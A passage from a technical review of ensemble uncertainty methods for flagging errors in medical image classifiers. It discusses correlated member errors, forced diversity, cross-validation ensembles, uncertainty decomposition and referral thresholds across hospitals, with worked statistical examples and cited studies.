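| Kvasir-SEG | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

With six passes each, augmentation beat dropout on all four datasets. It also won all 24 comparisons in a larger set with matched budgets, by 0.035 on average. With 50 passes, however, dropout matched six augmented copies on DRIVE and beat them on FIVES.

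The ensemble used about as many passes as augmentation but five times as much training. It was significantly better than augmentation on FIVES and ISIC 2018 and significantly worse on DRIVE. DRIVE has only 16 training images, which may be too few for five separately trained networks to be useful, though Maganti and Gowda did not test this. On the polyps, the ensemble's small lead was not significant, and it disappeared with mutual information instead of variance.

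A pixel's uncertainty can also be scored without extra computation, by the distance of its probability from 0.5. Across nine combinations of dataset and network design, augmentation beat this score in seven, by a small margin on average, and lost in two. In four of the nine, the score with the higher AUROC captured fewer errors than the other when a reviewer could check only 20% of the pixels.

Segmentation results don't transfer directly to classification. Segmenting an image involves thousands of linked decisions, and many of the errors lie along boundaries and thin structures, where Maganti and Gowda found that human annotators also disagree. A classifier makes one decision per image, so a missed cancer has no boundary pixels that could reveal the error. Augmentation also has an advantage in segmentation because slight changes to the image tend to move the predicted outline, so predictions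 for the altered copies disagree where the errors are. When a classifier misses a disease, flipping or rotating the image may not change its answer.

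## When do all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake?

The members of an ensemble make the same mistake when the same thing misleads all of them, such as wrong labels in the training set, a type of case that the training set lacks, an artefact from one scanner, or a flaw in pretrained weights that they share. Disagreement between the members cannot reveal such an error. If five networks each give a diseased eye a disease probability of 0.03, the variance and the mutual information are both zero. The same is true of a healthy eye that all five give 0.03, so no calculation on the outputs can tell the two eyes apart.

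A mean-based score can catch a shared error only if the members' predictions are uncertain, as when all five gave the earlier patient 0.45. If all five give 0.03, neither kind of rule flags the case.

### Five members that are each wrong on 10% of cases

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each wrong on 10% of cases, and takes the majority's label. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever at least three members are, which has the probability

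$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5=0.0086$$

All five are wrong on only one case in 100,000, so almost every error of the majority comes with at least one dissenting vote.

Real members' errors are correlated. Let $p$ be each member's error rate and $\rho$ the error correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two members' errors when 1 stands for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The probability that both members are wrong is

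$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two members each have an error rate of 0.1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.055, compared with 0.01 if their errors were independent. When one member is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time.

Going from two members to five requires an assumption about how errors cluster. The beta-binomial model gives each case its own difficulty, the chance that any one member gets it wrong, and lets the members err independently at that rate. The difficulties follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha=p(1/\rho-1)$ and $\beta=(1-p)(1/\rho-1)$, which are 0.1 and 0.9 here. Most cases are then easy and a few are hard for every member. The probability that all five are wrong is

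$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)(\alpha+2)(\alpha+3)(\alpha+4)}{(\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta+1)\cdots(\alpha+\beta+4)}=\frac{2.936}{120}=0.0245$$

The same model gives these results for other correlations:

| Error correlation | Majority wrong | All five wrong | Majority's errors that show no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 0.30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 29% |
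| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble is only slightly more accurate than one member. A doctor who checked every case with a dissenting vote would read 18.6% of all cases, and 2.4% of all cases would still be wrong. Adding members improves accuracy little, because even with infinitely many, the majority would be wrong on the 7.7% of cases whose difficulty exceeds 0.5.

Ensembles with the same error correlation between pairs of members can differ in how many of their errors are unanimous. Suppose instead that all five members give one common answer on a random half of the cases and err independently on the other half. The error correlation is again 0.5, but now the majority is wrong on 5.4% of cases and all five are wrong on 5.0%, so all five members agree on 92% of the majority's errors. To find its own figure, a hospital has to count unanimous errors on labelled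 images.

### Wrong labels, missing cases and shortcuts

If the specialists who graded the training photographs overlooked a type of faint lesion, every network learns to classify photographs that show it as healthy. Bagging barely changes this, since a member that trains on a random 80% of the photographs also sees about 80% of the wrong labels. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which bagging did not improve neural networks more than different random starts did. If the same specialists also graded the test photographs, the evaluation counts the shared error as a correct answer.

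Jin and colleagues illustrate with a sketch how missing cases lead to shared errors. Suppose severity runs from 0 (normal) to 4, and the training data contain only levels 0 and 4. Each member can separate the two perfectly with a boundary anywhere in the wide gap between them. The members' boundaries differ, so they disagree about level 2, but they all classify most level 1 cases as normal. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues report that disagreement was often less useful close to the normal class.

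A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mostly for very ill patients. The texture of that machine's images then predicts disease, and every network trained on the hospital's X-rays can learn to rely on it. All of these networks may call a sick patient healthy because the X-ray came from the standard machine.

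Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, found that what medical models have in common depends strongly on how an image was made. They compared 18 public image models by finding each image's nearest neighbours (the other images to which a model gives the most similar features) and counting how many neighbours two models shared. On chest X-rays, this overlap depended more on the source dataset and the radiographic view than on the medical findings. Classifiers built on several of these models could therefore learn the same shortcut, though the study did not test whether they do.

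### Random starts, dropout and pretrained weights

Different random starts can produce different mistakes even when the data and the network design are the same. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, each from several random starts. Snapshots from a single training run mostly gave an image the same label. Networks from different starts gave different labels much more often, and their weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

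In one experiment, dropout and three other ways of drawing weights related to the trained ones were used to make variants of a single network. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's. Separately trained networks better combined accuracy with differences in their predictions, and their advantage grew on harder datasets and with stronger networks. This helps explain why many dropout passes can repeat one network's confident mistake.

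With two classes and two equally accurate members, the rate of disagreement fixes the error correlation:

$$P(\text{different labels})=2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

On a two-class task, two networks that are each wrong on 10% of cases give different labels on 18% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 9% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. This calculation does not apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, because two networks can both be wrong and still give different labels.

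Many medical classifiers start from pretrained weights rather than random ones, as Tan and colleagues' retinal networks did, and this reduces the differences between ensemble members. Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes networks with different random starts as reliably ending in different low regions, or basins. Training runs that share an early phase can end up connected by a straight line along which the loss stays low, and pretraining is in effect a very long shared phase.

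Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when all its members start from the same pretrained checkpoint. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet five times with labels and five times with a self-supervised method, which needs no labels, then fine-tuned them on three sets of everyday photographs. For each pretraining method and photo set, they compared an ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with an ensemble of one network from each of the five checkpoints. The ensemble from five checkpoints was more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points. The largest gain was on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 64.7%.

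To check that members from one checkpoint shared a basin, Sadrtdinov and colleagues moved in a straight line from one member's weights to another's and found no significant drop in accuracy between them. They also raised the learning rate to make members leave the basin, but this made each member so much worse that the ensemble lost accuracy. A gentler method, which starts the later members from the first fine-tuned one, closed most of the gap on SUN-397 with labelled pretraining, but less of it on most other tasks.

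*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) gets its diversity from pretraining instead, by choosing among networks that differ in size, random seed, or the part of a large dataset they were pretrained on. *Ex Uno Pluria* points out that developers of large models usually release only one copy, so this option is often unavailable.

All these gains are in accuracy on everyday photographs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines errors instead and finds that errors in foundation models carry over to models fine-tuned from them.

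### Training members to differ

If shared errors come from members being too similar, an obvious remedy is to reward members for differing during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found that this usually harms strong networks. They use a general form of the earlier relation between disagreement and the Brier score, which holds for the standard training losses:

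$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average member loss}-\text{diversity}$$

Diversity is how much averaging the members' probabilities reduces the loss relative to the members' average. Greater diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity gained.

Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. With the logarithmic loss, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. If the reward for diversity pushes one member's probability down to 0.60, diversity rises from 0 to 0.02, but the average member loss rises from 0.010 to 0.135. The ensemble's loss rises to 0.114, more than ten times what it was.

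Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of three or four members each on four sets of everyday photographs. They added a term to the training loss, in one of four forms, that either encouraged or discouraged diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks less accurate and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, strongly encouraging diversity lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Discouraging diversity left accuracy similar or better in 74% of the large-network experiments.

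Abe and colleagues explain that large networks are right and confident about most images, and that making members differ more on those images is harmful. A training method that made members differ only on their errors would have to identify which answers were wrong, so it would already be a perfect error detector. They found that most of the images on which the added diversity made members differ more were ones that an ordinary ensemble had classified correctly.

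Members can also differ without such pressure if their designs differ. Abe and colleagues used 31 networks for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet to build more than a thousand ensembles of four. When the members were equally good on average, ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than those that used a single design. But the best ensembles used the strongest networks, whose predictions were nearly the same. Highly capable networks thus tend to give similar answers, including some of the same wrong ones.

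Abe and colleagues' result has several limits, some of which they point out themselves:

- Large networks that predict a number instead of a class can benefit from encouraged diversity, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Networks trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, suffer less from it.
- Jeffares and colleagues, in work that Abe and colleagues discuss, showed that one of the four training methods can reach degenerate solutions even with small networks and in regression. Part of the harm may therefore come from training members jointly, whatever their size.
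- The five separate checkpoints in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiment made members differ without a training penalty, and the ensembles improved.

Jin and colleagues consider diversity among members crucial for detecting cases unlike the training data. Abe and colleagues found the same harm on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs of the same ten classes, but new photographs are a much milder change than a disease stage missing from the training set.

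Their experiments also do not show whether forced diversity would help referral, since they measured accuracy, likelihood, the Brier score and calibration, but not how well the ensembles ranked their errors. An ensemble could lose accuracy and still rank its errors better, but that seems unlikely here because most of the added disagreement was on images that an ordinary ensemble gets right.

### Mixing architectures and foundation models on medical images

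The most direct medical measurement of shared mistakes comes from segmentation. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) froze 11 public pretrained encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features, and trained a small output layer on each one four times from different random seeds. They scored every test case by its Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. They then calculated how strongly the scores of two models were correlated across cases.

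The table gives the average correlation. The first two columns cover five encoders of similar design, and the last covers all the encoders in the pool except one closely related pair.

| Task | Same encoder, new random seed | Similar design, different pretraining | Different encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Left ventricle of the heart | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Brain tumours | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
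| Optic cup | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Members that share a frozen encoder fail on almost exactly the same cases, so training several output layers adds nearly nothing. This overstates the overlap in a deep ensemble, because Choi and colleagues varied only the output layer. Different pretraining lowers the correlation between members' errors, and mixed designs lower it further, but it stays near 0.6 or above on three of the five tasks. The two retinal tasks have the lowest correlations. Their 95 test photographs came from a different source than the training photographs, which may have made different encoders fail on different photographs.

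Design affects how correlated models are, even without pretraining. Choi and colleagues trained two standard designs, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, from scratch with eight random seeds each. Pairs of models with the same design were more correlated than mixed pairs, by 0.13 on the heart images and 0.32 on the optic cup.

They convert the correlation into an effective size, the number of independent models that a pool is worth. If $M$ models have an average failure correlation of $\rho$, it is

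$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

The formula follows from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly when the terms are correlated. The five members in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to 1.7 independent models, and adding more members at the same correlation cannot raise this above 2. Choi and colleagues counted a case as a failure if its Dice score fell in roughly the lowest third of all scores. By this definition, pools of four different encoders were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent models, depending on the task.

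Fine-tuning the encoders did not reliably help or consistently increase the ensemble's effective size. It did narrow the gap between models that shared a starting point and the rest, but this was partly because different encoders could become more alike.

For classification, the 2026 evidence is indirect. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that two public models shared, on average, fewer than one of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours and about three of a tissue slide's ten. The most similar pairs shared a training recipe or starting weights. For example, UNI and Phikon-v2, two pathology models trained with the same recipe, shared six of ten neighbours on tissue slides.

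Although their features differ, the models hold much the same diagnostic information. The same researchers fitted a simple linear map between the features of two models on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, and used it to move classifiers for 14 chest findings from one model to the other. The classifiers kept 98.7% of their AUROC on average. Classifiers built on different models could therefore still miss the same patients.

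Shen and colleagues also did not report how often their five pathology models were wrong together. However, adding models did not reliably improve the plain average's ranking of its errors. When the pool grew from three foundation models to five, the AUROC for misclassification rose on three of the seven tasks and fell on four. For example, it fell from 0.609 to 0.537 on triple-negative breast cancer and rose from 0.710 to 0.746 on broad categories of brain tumour.

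CALIFUSE is particularly vulnerable to shared errors. When all five classifiers agree, it keeps the most confident one's probabilities, so a unanimous mistake gets a higher pooled probability than it would from a plain average. Inconsistent evidence across parts of the slide can still lower the final confidence.

Outside medicine, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.421 within model families and 0.378 across them. At those correlations, choosing the members of a five-model ensemble from different families instead of the same one would raise its effective size only from 1.9 to 2.0.

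### Unequal benefits across patient groups

Members may share more of their errors on some groups of patients than on others, in which case the ensemble helps those groups less. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two sets of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. It compared ensembles of ten networks with the average member and repeated the comparison five times.

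On CheXpert, the networks had to recognise X-rays with no finding. The ensemble raised the AUROC for this task from 0.940 by 0.003 to 0.005, depending on which of the published figures one uses. The next table shows the gap between groups in the share of clear X-rays that the classifier correctly called clear:

| Groups compared | Gap for the average single network | Change with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
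| Under 40 and 40 or older | 0.174 | +0.008 |
| Men and women | 0.024 | +0.001 |
| White and non-white | 0.091 | 0.000 |

The ensemble slightly widened the age gap, which was already the largest, and left the racial gap unchanged. Most of the age gap comes from false alarms on healthy patients. The gap in missed disease, calculated from the other reported fairness figures, is about 0.03.

The effect was larger on the face images in FairFace. When the networks had to decide whether a person was at least 40 years old, the ensemble raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%. It found a larger share of the positive cases among men but not among women, which widened the gap between the two shares from 0.153 to about 0.17. The gaps changed significantly in four of the six combinations of task and group, though in some cases they narrowed.

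Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to diversity, measured much as Abe and colleagues measure it. The members' diversity differed greatly between groups when the ensemble changed the gap, and was similar when it did not. To test the cause, they built an artificial task from pictures of T-shirts and shirts. In one group, each picture came with a patch of random noise. In the other, they gradually replaced the noise with a second picture of the same type of garment, so that members could learn to rely on different pictures. The ensemble's effect on the gap went from −0.004 with pure noise to +0.055 with a complete second picture, and its gain in accuracy rose from 0.005 to 0.030.

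They also tested setting a separate decision threshold for each group as a remedy. On FairFace, this reduced the ensemble's gap between men and women to 0.157, close to that of the single networks, without loss of accuracy. But the thresholds depend on validation images from the same source. On UTKFace, thresholds learned from FairFace did not reduce the gaps to the intended 0.05.

Schweighofer and colleagues did not study referral, where differences in ensemble diversity between patient groups could matter more. Suppose each member is wrong on 10% of cases in two groups, but the error correlation is 0.2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Under a beta-binomial model, the majority is wrong on 4.8% of cases in the first group and 8.4% in the second. If doctors review every case on which the members disagree, 0.3% of cases remain wrong in the first group and 2.4% in the second, about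 eight times as many. Checking each member's accuracy by group would not reveal this difference, because every member is 90% accurate in both.

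## When does disagreement flag cases that are not errors?

Disagreement between ensemble members can flag correct answers when its cause has little to do with how hard the case is, such as one weak member or differences in the members' training data. Members can also disagree about images that specialists cannot classify conclusively. Each unnecessary referral takes up doctors' reading time, and if they can review only a fixed number of images, it takes the place of an image that may have been misclassified.

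### One weak or overconfident member

If all but one of $M$ members give the same probability and the last differs from them by $d$, the sample variance is $d^2/M$. Suppose four members give a healthy eye a disease probability of 0.05 and a weak fifth member gives 0.70. The variance is 0.085, but the average is 0.18, so the ensemble still correctly labels the eye negative. Even if the fifth member gave a probability of 1, the average would rise only to 0.24, while the variance would reach 0.18.

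One unreliable member can push errors far down a review queue. Suppose the four strong members give 950 healthy photographs a disease probability of 0.05 and 50 unclear ones a probability of 0.35, and 18 of the unclear photographs show disease. The fifth member gives each photograph a random number between 0 and 1. The ensemble labels all 1,000 photographs negative, making 18 errors. If doctors read the photographs with the highest average probability first, all 18 errors are among the first 50. If they read those with the highest variance first, about 285 healthy photographs come before the first unclear one.

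A random member is an extreme case, but a member can also create misleading spread without being any less accurate. Suppose four calibrated members agree on every image, and the fifth is overconfident because its logits are three times as large as theirs. With a threshold of 0.5, all five always give the same label:

| Four calibrated members | Overconfident member | Average | Sample variance | Chance that "negative" is wrong |
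|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.0003 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.0103 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.0019 | 10% |

The image most likely to be wrong has the lowest variance, because multiplying a logit near zero barely changes the probability. The average ranks the three images correctly. Temperature scaling each member would remove this spread. A hospital could use the scaled outputs only for the variance and calibrate the average separately, since Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging calibrated members leads to underconfidence.

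Dropout can create spread in a similar way, as it may have done on the healthy retinal photographs in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

### Members that trained on different images

Networks trained during cross-validation can be reused as an ensemble, but their training images differ, so they can disagree on cases the ensemble classifies correctly. In five-fold cross-validation, each network trains on a different 80% of the images. Suppose only one patient in the training set has a rare type of lesion. Four networks train on that patient's image and one does not. On a new patient with the same type of lesion, they might give disease probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The average of 0.66 gives the right label, but the variance of 0.098 is high, only because one network trained without an example of this lesion.

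*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) compared a cross-validation ensemble with a true deep ensemble. Of the 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation that it reviewed, seven had called a cross-validation ensemble a "deep ensemble". One reason is that nnU-Net, the standard software for medical segmentation, runs five-fold cross-validation by default and averages the predictions of the resulting networks.

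They then used nnU-Net to train five cross-validation networks and five networks that each saw all the training images and differed only in their random start and other training randomness. Design and settings were otherwise identical. The three datasets had outlines from several human readers for each image: 19 pelvic MRI scans with five readers, 89 abdominal CT scans with three, and 749 retinal photographs with six. Each cell below gives the cross-validation result and then the deep ensemble's, multiplied by 100:

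| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the agreed outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Average calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| AURC for finding poor outlines (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Match between uncertainty and reader differences (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
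| Distance between members' and readers' outlines (lower is better) | 16.2 / 16.8 | 8.8 / 9.2 | 8.2 / 8.6 |

The deep ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. A second calibration measure, which accounts for the boundaries of structures, gave the same result. The two ensembles were almost equally accurate.

The evidence on failure detection is weaker. Kirscher and colleagues ranked cases by how much the ensemble members' outlines differed. The deep ensemble had the lower (better) AURC each time, but the gains were small and none was statistically significant. Neither ensemble was consistently better on images from other sites or with unusual anatomy.

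The cross-validation ensemble tracked differences between human readers more closely than the deep ensemble on the CT scans and retinal photographs, but only by about one point on each dataset. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that the variation between folds partly resembles the variation between readers. They recommend deep ensembles for calibration and referral, and cross-validation ensembles for modelling ambiguity.

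The deep ensemble's members differ from the cross-validation members in two ways, because they all train on the same data and each has 25% more of it. Training five networks on one fixed 80% of the images would show how much of the gain in calibration comes from the extra data.

### What carries over to classification

*Lost in the Folds* tested only segmentation, so the size of its effects may differ in classification. Disagreement still has the same mixture of causes in classification, because that mixture comes from how the ensemble members are trained.

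Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured that mixture in classifiers. Let $p_{D,s}$ be the prediction of a network trained on dataset $D$ with random seed $s$, let $\bar p_D$ be the average over seeds for one dataset, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everything. The mutual information then splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_{D,s}H(p_{D,s})=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_D H(\bar p_D)}_{\text{different data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[H(\bar p_D)-\mathbb{E}_s H(p_{D,s})\bigr]}_{\text{training randomness}}$$

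A cross-validation ensemble trains only one network per dataset, so it can't separate disagreement due to different data from disagreement due to training randomness. To separate the two, Jain and Bates made many versions of each training set by randomly reweighting the images, and trained a whole ensemble on each version. The part due to different data was on average 0.11 times the part due to training randomness on CIFAR-10, 0.30 times on ImageNet and 0.66 times on a set of skin lesion images. A deep ensemble's mutual information correlated strongly with the part due to training randomness, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

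Differences in training data accounted for roughly 40% of the disagreement on the skin lesions, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. Like many medical datasets, the skin set was small, with only 900 training images, so each image matters more. For this task, Jain and Bates also trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen network, which may have reduced the training randomness and so raised the share due to data. Reweighting every image also changes the training data less than cross-validation, which leaves out a fifth of the images.

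### Cases on which human readers disagree

A referral rule can also flag an image because it is ambiguous. Doctors often disagree about such images, which makes it unclear whether the classifier's label is an error. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), clinicians at three Spanish hospitals who assessed 60 melanoma cases had a kappa of about 0.5. In *Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026), models that graded brain scans on the Fazekas scale, a rating of white matter damage, reached a kappa of 0.37 to 0.48 against the reference labels. That is within the range of agreement between human raters, so some of the models' apparent errors may be borderline cases.

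Whether a prediction counts as an error can depend on the choice of reference labels. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels that readers assigned from the images with labels taken from the radiology reports. Of 794 positive findings in the image labels, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. If an ensemble predicts one of these findings as positive but its members disagree, referring the case catches an error under the report labels but is a false alarm under the image labels.

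*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that expected calibration error has no clear meaning when readers genuinely disagree. Suppose 7 of 10 readers call each image in a group diseased, and a classifier gives each image a probability of 0.7. The calibration error is 0.3 if the majority label counts as correct, because every image is then positive, but 0 if the correct label is that of a randomly chosen reader.

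Disagreement between models is a poor guide to disagreement between people, as Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They used two non-medical datasets with many human labels per image: 3,572 photographs of facial expressions with up to 10 labels each, and the 10,000 everyday photographs of CIFAR-10H with about 51 each. They fine-tuned eight networks of three families on each task and counted how often the models, or the people, were unanimous:

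| | Facial expressions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 815 (22.8%) | 3,310 (33.1%) |
| Only the models disagree | 186 (5.2%) | 255 (2.6%) |
| Only the people disagree | 1,195 (33.5%) | 5,044 (50.4%) |
| People and models both disagree | 1,376 (38.5%) | 1,391 (13.9%) |

The models disagreed on 1,562 of the facial expression photographs. For at least 879 of these (56%), most of the models gave the label that most people had chosen. A rule that referred every photograph on which the models disagreed would therefore mostly refer photographs that most of the models had labeled correctly.

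Singh and Pakrashi are more worried by the photographs on which only people disagree, because the models' votes do not mark these as ambiguous. This is less of a problem for error detection. All eight models were wrong on only 103 of the 1,195 such facial expressions and on 8 of the 5,044 everyday photographs. Among the facial expressions that divided people, the models disagreed on 497 of their 600 errors. Their votes were thus much better at finding errors than at finding ambiguity.

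The count of ambiguous everyday photographs is also inflated, because a single dissenting vote makes a photograph count as ambiguous. If each of 51 people clicked on the wrong label 1% of the time, about 40% of unambiguous photographs would be counted as ambiguous.

### Splitting uncertainty into an image part and a model part

An ensemble would be more useful if clinics could learn from it why a case is uncertain. If the image is blurred, a technician can take another one. If the model has seen too few similar cases, a doctor should read the image and developers should collect more of them. Researchers call uncertainty from the image aleatoric and uncertainty from the model epistemic. They usually estimate the first by the average entropy of the members' predictions and the second by how much the members disagree.

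Gillis and Trappenberg call this split a modelling convention, because the same variation can belong to either part depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, a shadow that is impossible to interpret from one X-ray view may be obvious from two.

A more serious problem is that all members can fail to learn the same thing. Suppose five networks have never learned to recognise a lesion that any specialist would see, and all give a disease probability of 0.5. The entropy of 0.693 is then attributed entirely to the image and none of it to the models, so the clinic would retake a good photograph. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the same effect in a simulated regression task. Where the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, a deep ensemble made systematic errors and overestimated the noise, while its estimate of model uncertainty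 was low.

Earlier tests on non-medical data had found that the two parts overlap. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* covers a wide range of methods on ImageNet and finds none whose two scores each respond to only one source. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), researchers shrank the training set, which should raise only the model part, and separately corrupted the labels, which should raise only the image part. Each part responded to both changes.

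### Tests on chest X-rays, and the replies

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) tested whether uncertainty in medical classification can be split into a model part and an image part. They compared 13 methods on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public set of chest X-rays with labels of positive, negative or uncertain for 14 findings. For each method, they trained five networks of each of two small designs, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. If the split worked, the model part would be better than the image part at detecting images they had corrupted with noise, blur or masks. The image part would pick out the findings labelled uncertain, and the two parts would be largely uncorrelated.

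The image and model parts of the uncertainty were significantly correlated in almost all methods. For nearly every method, the best available score predicted the uncertain labels with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62, not far above chance. In several methods, the image part detected corrupted X-rays at least as well as the model part.

Ensembles came closest to separating model uncertainty from image uncertainty. With both network designs, model uncertainty was better than image uncertainty at detecting corrupted X-rays, both for deep ensembles and for shallow ensembles, which need less computation. Ensembles were also among the best methods at detecting errors, where most methods had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.75. Baur and colleagues recommend ensembles whenever possible but advise caution with the split between model and image uncertainty.

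Corrupted images are not an entirely fair test of the theory. Heavy blur makes an X-ray unfamiliar to the network but also destroys information, so both the model part and the image part of the uncertainty should rise. Baur and colleagues also reported only the best of three scores (total, image part and model part) for each method and task, and a clinic could not pick the best score in advance without labelled images.

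Several papers agree that the entropy split is unreliable and propose training its epistemic and aleatoric parts separately. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), one output of the network learns to predict the network's errors and another learns the ambiguity in the labels, and neither affects the other's training. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two parts without harming predictions, and the aleatoric part tracked disagreement between annotators.

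*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by ambiguous inputs from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge, but its method depends on labels for ambiguity. On text data, removing the output trained on ambiguity cut the correlation between the estimated input uncertainty and its target from 0.785 to 0.356, and disagreement between ensemble members did not make up for the loss. A hospital that wants to separate the two in this way would therefore need several readers to label the same images. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the ordinary ensemble and calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

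*CUPID* (2026) reports a more optimistic medical result with an add-on that produces both scores from a single trained network. The image score was best at finding errors in glaucoma detection (AUROC 0.870), and the model score was best on the skin lesions of HAM10000 (0.855). The researchers conclude that the method separates the two sources of uncertainty and that the main source differs between datasets. These results do not prove that the scores measure different causes, but they do mean that a hospital would need its own labelled images to know which score to use.

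### One cut-off at two hospitals

A cut-off set on one hospital's images can refer a very different share at another. Suppose the uncertainty scores at the first hospital are normally distributed and the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so that it refers 5% of images. At a second hospital, a different scanner raises every score by 0.7 standard deviations, and the classifier's accuracy is unchanged. The share referred is now

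$$1-\Phi(1.645-0.7)=1-\Phi(0.945)=0.17$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every 1,000 images, doctors would read 172 instead of 50. Other changes have other effects:

| Scores at the second hospital | Share referred |
|---|---|
| Same as at the first | 5% |
| Mean higher by 0.7 standard deviations | 17% |
| Mean lower by 0.7 standard deviations | 1% |
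| Same mean, standard deviation 30% larger | 10% |

A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise. Doctors notice when their workload triples, but they may mistake a drop in referrals for an improvement while misclassified images go unreviewed.

The AUROC for misclassification and the AURC cannot reveal this problem, because a uniform rise in the scores leaves the ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues also compared rankings, not fixed cut-offs, in their tests on slides from unfamiliar medical centres.

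In Singh and Pakrashi's results, a fixed cut-off of 0.95 average confidence accepted 84.0% of the everyday photographs but only 49.1% of the facial expressions. The tasks differed and the models were trained separately, so two hospitals using the same classifier would probably differ less. In Tan and colleagues' retinal comparison, the nominal 5% review rate rose to at least 9% because the test images contained more early disease.

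### Local validation and fixed review budgets

A hospital can set the referred share without labels. To refer about 5% of images, it runs the classifier on its own recent images and places the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 1,000 independent images, the true share referred will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 200, it could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Two photographs from one patient are not independent, so the hospital should count patients rather than images.

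Checking safety requires labelled images, including some that the system accepted. If 2% of accepted negatives are missed disease, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 misses on average, with a standard error of more than 4. If doctors read 300 accepted images and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Where specialists often disagree, several should label each image.

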